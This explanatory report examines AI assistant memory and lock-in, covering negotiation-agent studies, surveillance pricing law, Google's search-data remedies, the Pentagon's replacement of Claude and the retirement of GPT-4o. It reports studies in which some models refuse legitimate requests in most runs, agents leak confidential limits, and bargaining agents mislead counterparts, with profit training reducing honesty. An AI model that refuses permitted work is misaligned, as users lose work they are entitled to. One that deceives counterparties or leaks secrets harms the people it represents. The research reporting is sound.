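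Google places ads around and within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Google's documentation, as reviewed in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), these ads come from existing search and shopping campaigns through the usual auction systems and signals. The documentation doesn't establish that Google uses Gemini chats or memory to choose ads.

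### When the limit slips out

An assistant can reveal a user's spending limit without stating it. Alavi and Nozari had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of six invented consumers, ranging from a graduate student to a serious audiophile, and assigned each consumer a limit between $50 and $500. The agent saw a description of the consumer but not the limit. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the limit. Its estimates rose by a dollar for each dollar increase in the assigned limit. When the agent was instead given a numerical budget and told to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

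Removing the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts hardly helped, since the estimates still rose by 93 cents. The agent's questions revealed the shopper's limit, for example by weighing up a $40 difference that an audiophile would ignore. Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions to the agent can't prevent this, because it reveals the limit by shopping as its user would. They suggest changes such as placing an anonymous intermediary between buyer and seller, which would make the service somewhat less personalised.

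The result may not fully apply to real people. The limits were the researchers' guesses about fictional characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the analyst, so all three had the same stereotypes of what a graduate student spends. But a memory store holds far more information about a person than the few sentences of description this agent had.

Agents also reveal secrets directly. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that spoke for one party while the other side probed and applied pressure. In one example, an agent selling a used car must hide that the owner would accept $12,000 and is keen to sell. Nine models did fairly well overall, but they leaked a withheld fact in 12% of runs on the original cases and 18% on new ones. They revealed a private limit in 2% of runs on the original cases and 9% on the new ones. Some of the cases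 did not involve a price.

Three other models leaked in at most 3% of runs but refused legitimate requests in at least 67%. Better instructions and further training shifted the balance between leaks and refusals but did not remove the trade-off. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone, so the company has both experience with the problem and an interest in it.

### Whether agents can exploit what they know

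In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that in five models, bargainers who knew both sides' price limits got less than half of the gain from a deal, though in theory they should capture most of it. Two copies of a model haggled over a cheap good such as rice or soap, naming prices at the same time for up to six rounds. The buyer got 58% to 70% of the gain when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them.

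The opening offers explain this result. In about two thirds of runs, an agent that didn't know the other side's limit opened by asking for more than the other side could accept. Informed agents asked for less at first and then conceded more, so not knowing the limit had the same effect as being stubborn. Informed agents also misled the other side about their own limits, but gained nothing by it. This weakness may not last, because training a small open model to maximise its profit made it bargain more effectively but less honestly.

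Models also do badly at turning a description of someone into a price. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) had models sell vehicle upgrades to simulated buyers after reading a description of each buyer. They closed more than 99% of deals, but the most profitable model earned only slightly more than random pricing and far less than a simple rule for making concessions. This weakness gives users limited protection, since a seller could feed the same information to ordinary pricing software. Alavi and Nozari cite research by Shiller in which browsing histories alone were highly effective for estimating what people would pay.

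A stronger model has so far been a more reliable advantage than extra information. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. In two of the four parallel markets, people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

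People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, while people represented by Opus rated theirs at 4.05. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the agents learned about them only from a ten-minute interview, so the experiment provides little evidence about what years of memory would add.

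Larger models from one family got better deals in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and results across the models it tested. A model can also do better in one role than the other. In the procurement simulations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers got between 53% and 91% of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models, but less than half with four of the nine models tested. A company should test one of these models as a buyer before letting it make purchases.

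### Personalised prices in practice and in law

There is no public evidence that anyone has used an assistant's memory to set the price a particular user pays. The documented commercial use is advertising. Models have steered wealthy users to more expensive flights, but only in a laboratory, where they chose from lists with fixed prices. Personalized pricing would be hard to detect, because each customer normally sees only their own price. An auditor would have to send identical requests from accounts with different memories and compare the offers.

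In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published preliminary findings that companies use a wide range of personal data to set individual prices. Priyanshu and colleagues list location, browser history and mouse movements among the signals that researchers and regulators have examined. The FTC calls this "surveillance pricing", a term that covers targeted offers as well as prices (Nordqvist, 2026, *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*). By that definition, an ad that shows a discount only to people whose chats suggest they are hesitating could count, even if the list price is the same for everyone.

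A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on personalised pricing in August 2026, and the FTC scheduled its own proceeding for September. According to Forkast, the FTC can require companies to disclose the practice but can't ban it outright.

States have gone further, mostly starting with food. Maryland's law, which took effect on October 1, 2026, restricts large food retailers and delivery services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) reports that in July New Jersey became the third state to act, after Maryland and Connecticut, and that its ban on surveillance pricing for groceries lets shoppers sue. New York City's council has approved a ban covering goods and services generally, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

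New York State has required disclosure of personalized pricing since 2025, and a federal judge upheld that law against a free-speech challenge, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*. In June 2026 the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would move the state from disclosure to an outright ban, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) lists penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. The governor has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the act, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Just Voted to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

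A ban on individual prices would stop a shop from charging one customer 60 and another 40 for the same good based on their data. It might not cover an assistant that has data showing its user is well off and recommends a $601 seat when a $91 one is available, because each seat costs the same for everyone.

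## Comparison with the data power of search engines and social networks

Companies used personal data to influence what people see and buy long before AI assistants existed. Data gave search engines and social networks several advantages that work in different ways, and an assistant's memory provides only some of them. The common prediction that assistants will repeat this history does not separate these advantages. In this prediction, a company offers a useful service, collects data from its users, improves the service with that data, and eventually gets too far ahead for anyone to catch.

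### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways companies learn from data. In across-user learning, a company pools many customers' data to improve the service for all of them. If thousands of people skip the first result for a search, the search engine can move it down for the next person. In within-user learning, a company uses one customer's data to improve the service for that customer. Oxera's *Is knowledge power* gives the example of the Nest thermostat, which adapts to the household that uses it.

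The two kinds of learning protect an incumbent differently. In a simplified form, the value of a service to one user is

$$V = q + A(N) + w(h)$$

where $q$ is the quality that doesn't depend on user data, $A(N)$ is what the company has learned from its $N$ users together, and $w(h)$ is what it has learned from this user's own history $h$. A rival with the same $q$ and no data is behind by $A(N)$ with everyone, including people who have never used either service. Across-user learning therefore helps the incumbent win new customers, whose data can extend its lead. The rival is behind by $w(h)$ only with people who already have a history with the incumbent, so within-user learning helps a company keep customers but does little to attract them.

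Hagiu and Wright explain in Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) that data creates a network effect only when a product learns across users, because only then does one person benefit from others joining. They warn that people who treat all learning from data as a network effect tend to exaggerate lock-in. Lock-in also depends on the shape of the learning curve. If a thermostat learns all it needs in two weeks, a rival's can catch up just as quickly. An assistant that is still learning useful things about someone after two years is harder to replace.

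Assistant memory belongs in $w(h)$, since knowing about one user's nut allergy doesn't improve the answers other users get. But a provider that trains its models on users' chats also learns across users, so one conversation can add to both $w(h)$ and $A(N)$. The two advantages call for different remedies. Letting a user take her history elsewhere reduces the incumbent's lead in $w(h)$, while requiring the incumbent to share pooled data with rivals reduces its lead in $A(N)$.

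### How much pooled data matters in web search

Google has about 90% of the world's web search market, which competition authorities have attributed partly to its advantage in data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against others in an experiment first published in January 2025. They recruited 2,354 US desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

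When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. After the two weeks, these people chose again without payment, and 33% of them stayed with Bing. They made up about 19% of everyone who received the offer, compared with the 1.2% who chose Bing in the first group. Two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

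A third group was offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who kept it said they had forgotten to change back or had been too lazy to.

To estimate the value of data, the researchers used Bing's own records of 43,991 new search terms. They measured how often people clicked the top result as Bing gained experience with each term. The click rate $r$ rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches $n$:

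$$r \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

On this curve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 searches helps as much as going from one million to two million. With all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Allcott and colleagues then simulated what several policies would do to the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Policy | Google's share | Benefit per user per year |
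|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its search and click data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |

Data sharing has almost no effect in the simulation because it improves Bing only slightly and most Google users never learn of the improvement. Even with Bing's results in reverse order, its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a change too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

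The estimates of data's value are the weakest part of the study. They rest on strong assumptions and come only from new search terms, and the researchers call this part speculative. Bing also already had a great deal of data, and on a logarithmic curve the first data is worth the most, so a new company could gain much more than Bing would. The experiment left out mobile phones, and its participants were richer and better educated than American adults in general.

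Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the company with the most data wins because of its data. They also suggest that a low switching cost is not enough to make people leave. The researchers estimated that changing search engines cost users less than a cent, yet most people stayed with Google, partly because they underestimated Bing.

A short trial is less informative for an assistant than for a search engine. A new user can see nearly everything Bing offers on the first day, but a new assistant without her history will seem worse than it would after a few months, so she could underestimate it after a two-week trial. Importing her history first would make the trial fairer. However, many people already use several assistants, so they may have fewer mistaken beliefs about rivals than Google's users had about Bing.

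### The order to share Google's data

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give approved competitors two sets of data for no more than the cost of supplying them. One describes Google's index of the web, including when Google first found each page and how likely the page is to be spam. The other is the user data that Google uses for two sets of models, GLUE and RankEmbed. Google must provide this user data at least twice. Google can keep its algorithms and ranking signals secret. Competitors may use the data in generative AI products as well as in search engines.

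Google appealed in January 2026, objecting among other things to sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). In May, Judge Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal. He reasoned that nobody could yet assess the harm to Google because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and list of recipients were unsettled (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension (MLex, 2026).

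The government has appealed too, because it wants tougher remedies. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has told the trial court that the government is seeking measures beyond the order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports. More than two years after the ruling, there is no evidence of how data sharing affects competition in practice.

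Experts disagree about the order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, thinks the court cut back the government's proposals so much that data sharing may achieve little. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) argues that the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the largest search engine. The European Union imposes a similar duty under the Digital Markets Act, and Google has also appealed against it. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that it would have to hand over private searches "without sufficient anonymization".

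Google has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but the problem is real. Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* points out that removing personal information from a data set may not prevent people from being identified. Chats would be even harder to anonymise, because a conversation about a custody dispute, a rare illness and a job at a small-town school can identify someone without naming her.

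A similar order for assistants would also fail to address the lock-in that memory creates. Pooled, anonymous chats could help a rival train a better model, but a user who switched to that rival would still have to tell it about herself all over again. She needs her own history, under her own name, and a provider can give her that without exposing anyone else's account.

### What happened when telephone numbers became portable

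Toll-free telephone numbers provide an older test of how portability affects prices. Before May 1993, an American business that changed telephone companies had to give up its 800 number, even after years of advertising it. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive* found that AT&T and MCI lowered their toll-free prices when businesses gained the right to keep their numbers. Prices fell more on larger contracts, which fits the idea that big customers had been more locked in.

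The rules at the time required the companies to charge old and new customers the same prices. The market was also growing quickly, which should have encouraged low prices to attract newcomers. Viard nevertheless concluded that the companies had gained more by charging locked-in customers higher prices. Growth in the number of assistant users may therefore protect against hold-up less than it seems to.

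But switching costs don't always raise prices. Cabral's *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* shows that they give sellers more power over existing customers but also make sellers compete harder for new ones. In a market that is already very competitive, such as one with two evenly matched sellers, the second effect is stronger and switching costs can lower prices. If the leading assistants are as evenly matched as users' satisfaction scores suggest, portability could protect long-standing customers while giving companies less reason to offer new ones good deals.

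A telephone number is also much easier to move than a memory. It works the same way with the new company, whereas an imported history may lose details or record guesses as facts. Part of the switching cost would remain, so any effect on prices would probably be smaller.

### Where assistants differ from older platforms

An assistant's record of a person can go deeper than a search engine's. Someone worried about losing her job might search for "severance pay rules" and click on a government page. She might tell an assistant that her manager has stopped inviting her to meetings, that her savings would last two months, and that she won't move because of her father. The search suggests a concern, while the conversation also contains her reasons and limits. Dash and colleagues found that about half of ChatGPT's memory entries recorded something psychological, which suggests that such material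 is common.

The older platforms often have a wider record, however. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) describes how Google extended its tracking from search to the rest of the web, partly by acquiring companies such as YouTube and the advertising company DoubleClick. Google can collect data about people who never tell it anything, whereas an assistant depends mainly on what users tell it and which accounts they connect. Google and Meta run both assistants and advertising networks, so they could combine the two kinds of record, which a company with only an assistant cannot do.

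Leaving an assistant is easier than leaving a social network in one respect, because a user's friends don't have to move with her. Even a perfect copy of her posts and photographs is of limited use on a social network where she knows nobody, but her history with an assistant can be useful at a new company even if nobody she knows uses it. This advantage shrinks if she shares projects or workspaces with other people.

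Assistants can also act for their users. A search engine ranks ten hotels and leaves the choice to the user, who can scroll down or try another site. An assistant may pick one, book it and write to the user's colleagues about the arrangements. That saves time, but the user may never see the other nine. Any bias in the ranking can then determine which hotel is booked, and the user has fewer chances to notice and correct it.

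Outsiders can measure a search engine's influence fairly directly. *An engine not a camera* (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange Google Search and Bing results pages and measured how the changes affected clicks. Because a results page is a list, researchers can move one item without changing the rest. An assistant's influence, by contrast, may lie in a reassuring tone or an omitted alternative, and its answer to the same question can differ between users. Researchers can still compare accounts with different memories, but they have to decide which differences in wording matter.

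A person can understand an assistant's written memories of her more easily than the numbers inside a ranking system, even if she can't tell when the memories affected an answer.

### Deeper surveillance or a more open market

Some critics expect assistants to extend what Shoshana Zuboff called surveillance capitalism, a business model in which companies record people's behaviour, predict it, and profit from influencing it. Google's history supports their concern. Vaheesan, who works for an anti-monopoly group that filed briefs against the company, notes that Google at first rejected this model and sold ads tied to the words people searched for. It adopted surveillance advertising after it went public in 2004 and Wall Street pressed it for new revenue. An assistant company's present restraint is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once investors expect more, and by then it may have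 stored years of what users confided in it.

Dorri and Zwick distinguish memory power from surveillance. The imbalance they describe doesn't depend on advertising, so paying for an ad-free assistant removes one reason for the company to exploit its record of the user, but the company can still do so. Under their definition, the user could also hold the advantage, for example if she kept full transcripts and her provider deleted its copies.

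Others expect a more contestable market, in which rivals can enter easily enough to discipline the leading companies. Users can download their chat histories as text that another company's model can process, whereas no single user can give a competitor a search engine's pooled click data, which is useful mainly in bulk. In *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, Riley (2025), who works for the Data Transfer Initiative, called AI "fairly open" in this respect, noting that leading services usually allow downloads and were adopting shared protocols for connecting to other software. But he also thought some attempts to lock up personal data were inevitable.

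The argument that rivals can win users away is stronger for assistants than it was for social networks, but it mostly addresses users' dependence on a provider. If users can leave easily, a provider has less room to raise prices or worsen its service. The provider can still use what it knows about users to target ads or steer their decisions, and it keeps a copy of a departing user's data unless it chooses to delete it. Competition may not stop these practices if they are profitable and hard to see, because rivals can adopt them too.

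## Organisations that rely on an AI system's accumulated knowledge

One person can often re-teach a new assistant in a day or so, but an organisation has to move the working knowledge of many people, some of whom have left. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to handle claims. The system holds policy documents, old correspondence, and a history of decisions and the reasons for them, such as why the claims team stopped sending cars to a certain garage. It also holds instructions for the insurer's agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks), such as passing any water-damage claim above 5,000 to a human. With use, the agents also build up workflows, such as the order in which they check a storm claim against weather records and earlier claims at the same address.

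Some of this knowledge may exist nowhere else. Claims handlers who used to write memos about unusual cases can now explain those cases to the assistant, and new staff can ask the assistant instead of a colleague. After some years, perhaps nobody at the firm could assess a subsidence claim without the assistant.

### Four sources of dependence

The insurer could find it hard to leave for four reasons, each with its own remedy.

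| Source | What the insurer would lose | What would reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Case records, decision history and agent instructions | A full export that another system can use |
| Integrations | Links to the claims database, email and payment software, and the security approvals for them | Standard connections, or a second system that already has approval |
| Human skill | Staff who can assess a claim unaided | Written procedures and regular practice |
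| Model quality | Work that no rival's model does as well | A better rival |

Strictly speaking, only the data is memory. An agent includes both data and integrations. The firm can copy the agent's instructions as text, but it has to rebuild the agent's links to other software.

If the insurer can work on all four problems at once, the slowest determines how long it takes to leave:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{data}},\ T_{\text{integrations}},\ T_{\text{skill}},\ T_{\text{model}})$$

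Suppose a firm wants to leave its AI provider and a good enough rival model already exists. Exporting the data takes two weeks, retraining staff takes three months, and rebuilding and approving the connections takes nine months. If the firm does all three at once, leaving takes nine months, and an instant export wouldn't shorten that. Better data portability helps only when the data is what delays the move. That could well be the case if the old system has the only record of why the firm adopted a rule and the provider won't release it.

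### Who holds the memory in a business product

Loomba and Leong note in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that a memory store can look much like a conventional database. An organisation could therefore hold its AI system's memory store itself, and whether it does depends on how it buys the system.

The provider of a subscription service usually hosts the memory, and the customer's administrators set some of the rules. When Anthropic brought memory to its Team and Enterprise plans in September 2025, it gave each project a separate memory and let Enterprise administrators turn the feature off for their whole organisation. Turning memory off limits what the system keeps, but it doesn't give the customer a copy that a rival's system can use.

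A company that builds its own software around a model has more control, since it can store every conversation on its own servers. But providers increasingly offer to store conversations for their customers. According to Earendil, OpenAI's main service for developers keeps responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and a similar Gemini service keeps them for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. If the customer's software saves only the final answers and a reference number, the rest of the history is in a database the provider controls. Some services also encrypt the messages that one agent sends another, so the company running the agents can't read them. This makes it harder for the company to switch providers or to explain a bad decision afterwards.

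Some hidden material can't move even between one provider's own models. Anthropic, for example, tells developers in its documentation to remove a model's reasoning blocks when they switch to another model. A customer that would lose this material in an ordinary upgrade has little reason to stay with the provider to keep it.

Earendil proposes testing portability by exporting a session, cancelling the old provider's access, and having another provider's model continue the work. The new model must be able to interpret the exported record, but its answers can differ from the old model's. A company could run this test on a small project before committing a large one.

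Memory can also spread beyond the assistant into other software. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes workplace agents for procurement, contract drafting and IT support that connect to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared technical standard. The standard should make a replacement agent easier to connect. But an agent can move information between a calendar, a file store and a ticketing system without a prompt from the user, so an export from the assistant alone may miss some of the information it used.

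### The Pentagon's reliance on Claude

In the best-documented attempt to replace an AI provider, the provider did not hold the customer's memory. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

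After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked the defence software company Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, saw a risk that the software might refuse a task or stop working during the next operation. He told Fortune that the leadership had a "whoa moment" when it realised how much it depended on a single provider with no alternative.

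On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". In early March the Pentagon told its departments to remove Claude within 180 days.

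### How long the replacement took

Estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied widely because people were timing different things. "It's simple to swap out the models," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but each connection needed separate attention and any replacement had to pass security reviews. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, published before the designation, cited people who expected the military to go three months or longer without an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. Operators would have to change how they fed data to the models and check that the replacements worked as expected. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said even starting to move operations in Iran off Claude would take more than a month, according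 to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, gave the longest estimate. In Reuters reporting published by Air Force Times (2026), he said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff slowed the change themselves. A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle.

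The Pentagon finished faster than Saunders had estimated but missed its own 180-day deadline. On September 10, just after that deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). 吳 (2026), citing the BBC, reported in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* that officials had confirmed the end of all use by October 12, but that Claude had still supported operations against Iran at the start of that month. The replacement therefore took about seven months. Few companies could match that, since the Pentagon had a presidential order and several leading AI companies eager for the work.

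### How much of the difficulty was memory

Memory explains very little of the delay, because Anthropic had no record of the Pentagon's work to withhold. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied the model to the Pentagon or its contractors. According to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed, and it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

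In the complaints that Reuters collected in March, developers expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create prompts and workflows for Maven, and had to rebuild parts of its software. None of the complaints concerned a memory store, though the prompts and workflows come closest because they contain accumulated know-how. Palantir could keep the text of its own prompts, but it still had to adapt them to another model and test the result.

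Integrations and approvals account for most of the reported work, and they also affect how useful a model is once deployed. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of connections in GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, which did not let staff build agents or link the assistant to their email.

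Model quality mattered more at the start. In February, an official conceded that a quick replacement would be difficult because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster than either. He had led the fight against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, rivals can erase a lead in model quality with a new release, without the customer having to do anything.

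Staff had not lost their skills. Some went back to searching data with tools such as Excel, which was slower. The military had used Claude for only about two years, so this is weak evidence of what happens when an organisation stops practising a task for a decade. Staff also had to learn how to supervise a different model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that people might keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

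Memory could be a much larger part of the problem for a company whose provider hosts its agents and their histories. Such a company could not copy Palantir's approach of keeping the prompts and replacing the model.

### The government's power over Anthropic

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic less bargaining power than Michael's alarm suggests. Hegseth threatened either to exclude the company from defence work or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. When Trump ordered a phase-out, he also warned of civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during it. The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude while it installed the alternatives, which strengthened its position during the dispute. Trump's warning may have been unnecessary, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help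 the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government could also threaten Anthropic's other business in a way that an ordinary customer could not. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on civilian work. Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

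Anthropic kept some leverage, mostly because of what it could build next. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the company was offering for cyber defence. Neither of these contacts depended on stored records of the government's past.

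### What the courts decided

The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court set aside the designation made under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

Less than a month later, on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. The broader 2018 law in that case covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to perform a function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over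 Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that, according to the majority, good intentions make no difference. Anthropic objected that it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber".

On this reasoning, a customer can hold all its own data and still depend on its supplier for the next model. An export tool does not remove this dependence, so the customer needs another supplier or a model it can retrain itself.

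Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, adding suppliers strengthens the Pentagon's position without protecting the suppliers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

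### European rules on leaving a supplier

European law already requires some providers and customers to prepare for a switch. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud services, probably including most AI assistants sold as online software. As adopted, it says a business customer can't be required to give more than two months' notice before leaving. The provider must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

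The act does not mention memory or agent histories by name, but it defines exportable data broadly, to include inputs, outputs and metadata that the customer's use of the service generates directly or indirectly. Transcripts, uploaded files and an agent's finished work should therefore qualify. A memory entry that the system writes from an employee's chats probably does too, even if it is an inference. If so, the act gives businesses a broader portability right than the GDPR gives individuals.

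Hidden reasoning and encrypted summaries are harder cases, because the act excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. A provider may also withhold data about its service's internal workings if releasing it would endanger trade secrets, but only if withholding it doesn't obstruct or delay the switch. A customer could argue that withholding an encrypted summary of a six-month project would obstruct the switch, because the next system needs it. The act also exempts largely custom-built services from some of its duties, so a bank may have less protection with an agent built for it than with a standard product.

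The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms that rely on an outside technology service for a critical or important function to have a documented and tested exit plan. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. Their contracts must also provide for the return of their data in an easily accessible format, including if the provider becomes insolvent.

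DORA doesn't name AI memory either, and a bank could satisfy an undemanding auditor with a plan that covers its documents but overlooks its agents' instructions. To expose this gap, the bank could switch off its usual AI system for a week and have its staff, or a second system, handle real cases. This would show which records were missing, which connections failed and which tasks its staff had forgotten how to do.

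Michael drew a similar lesson from the Pentagon's experience, calling it a mistake to have relied on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Keeping a second system approved and in regular use costs money every month, but it gives the customer a credible alternative when its main supplier proposes worse terms.

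## Public resistance when a familiar model is withdrawn

An organisation with a second supplier can switch to it, but people who have grown fond of one model may not accept another. If enough of them protest or cancel their subscriptions, withdrawing the model becomes expensive for the provider, even though the model has done nothing to stay in service.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

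OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed course within a day, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying customers could soon choose GPT-4o again. But in September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected.

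On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models and added controls over ChatGPT's tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand among the paying customers who could choose the model, and 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people.

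In Wu's data, the campaign's posting peaked around the retirement, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o on February 13 as planned. It let business and university customers keep using the model until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Developers could still use some versions through the API, the interface that lets other software call a model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the end date for that access.

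Some users have not given up on GPT-4o. In October 2026, a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that others could run it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Users have mourned later models too. In November, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of that model found its coming retirement "painful" and thought its replacement inferior.

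### Who protested, and why

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow".

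Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% versus 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. OpenAI may therefore have added to the resistance by removing the model without warning, although a correlation between two kinds of wording can't prove it.

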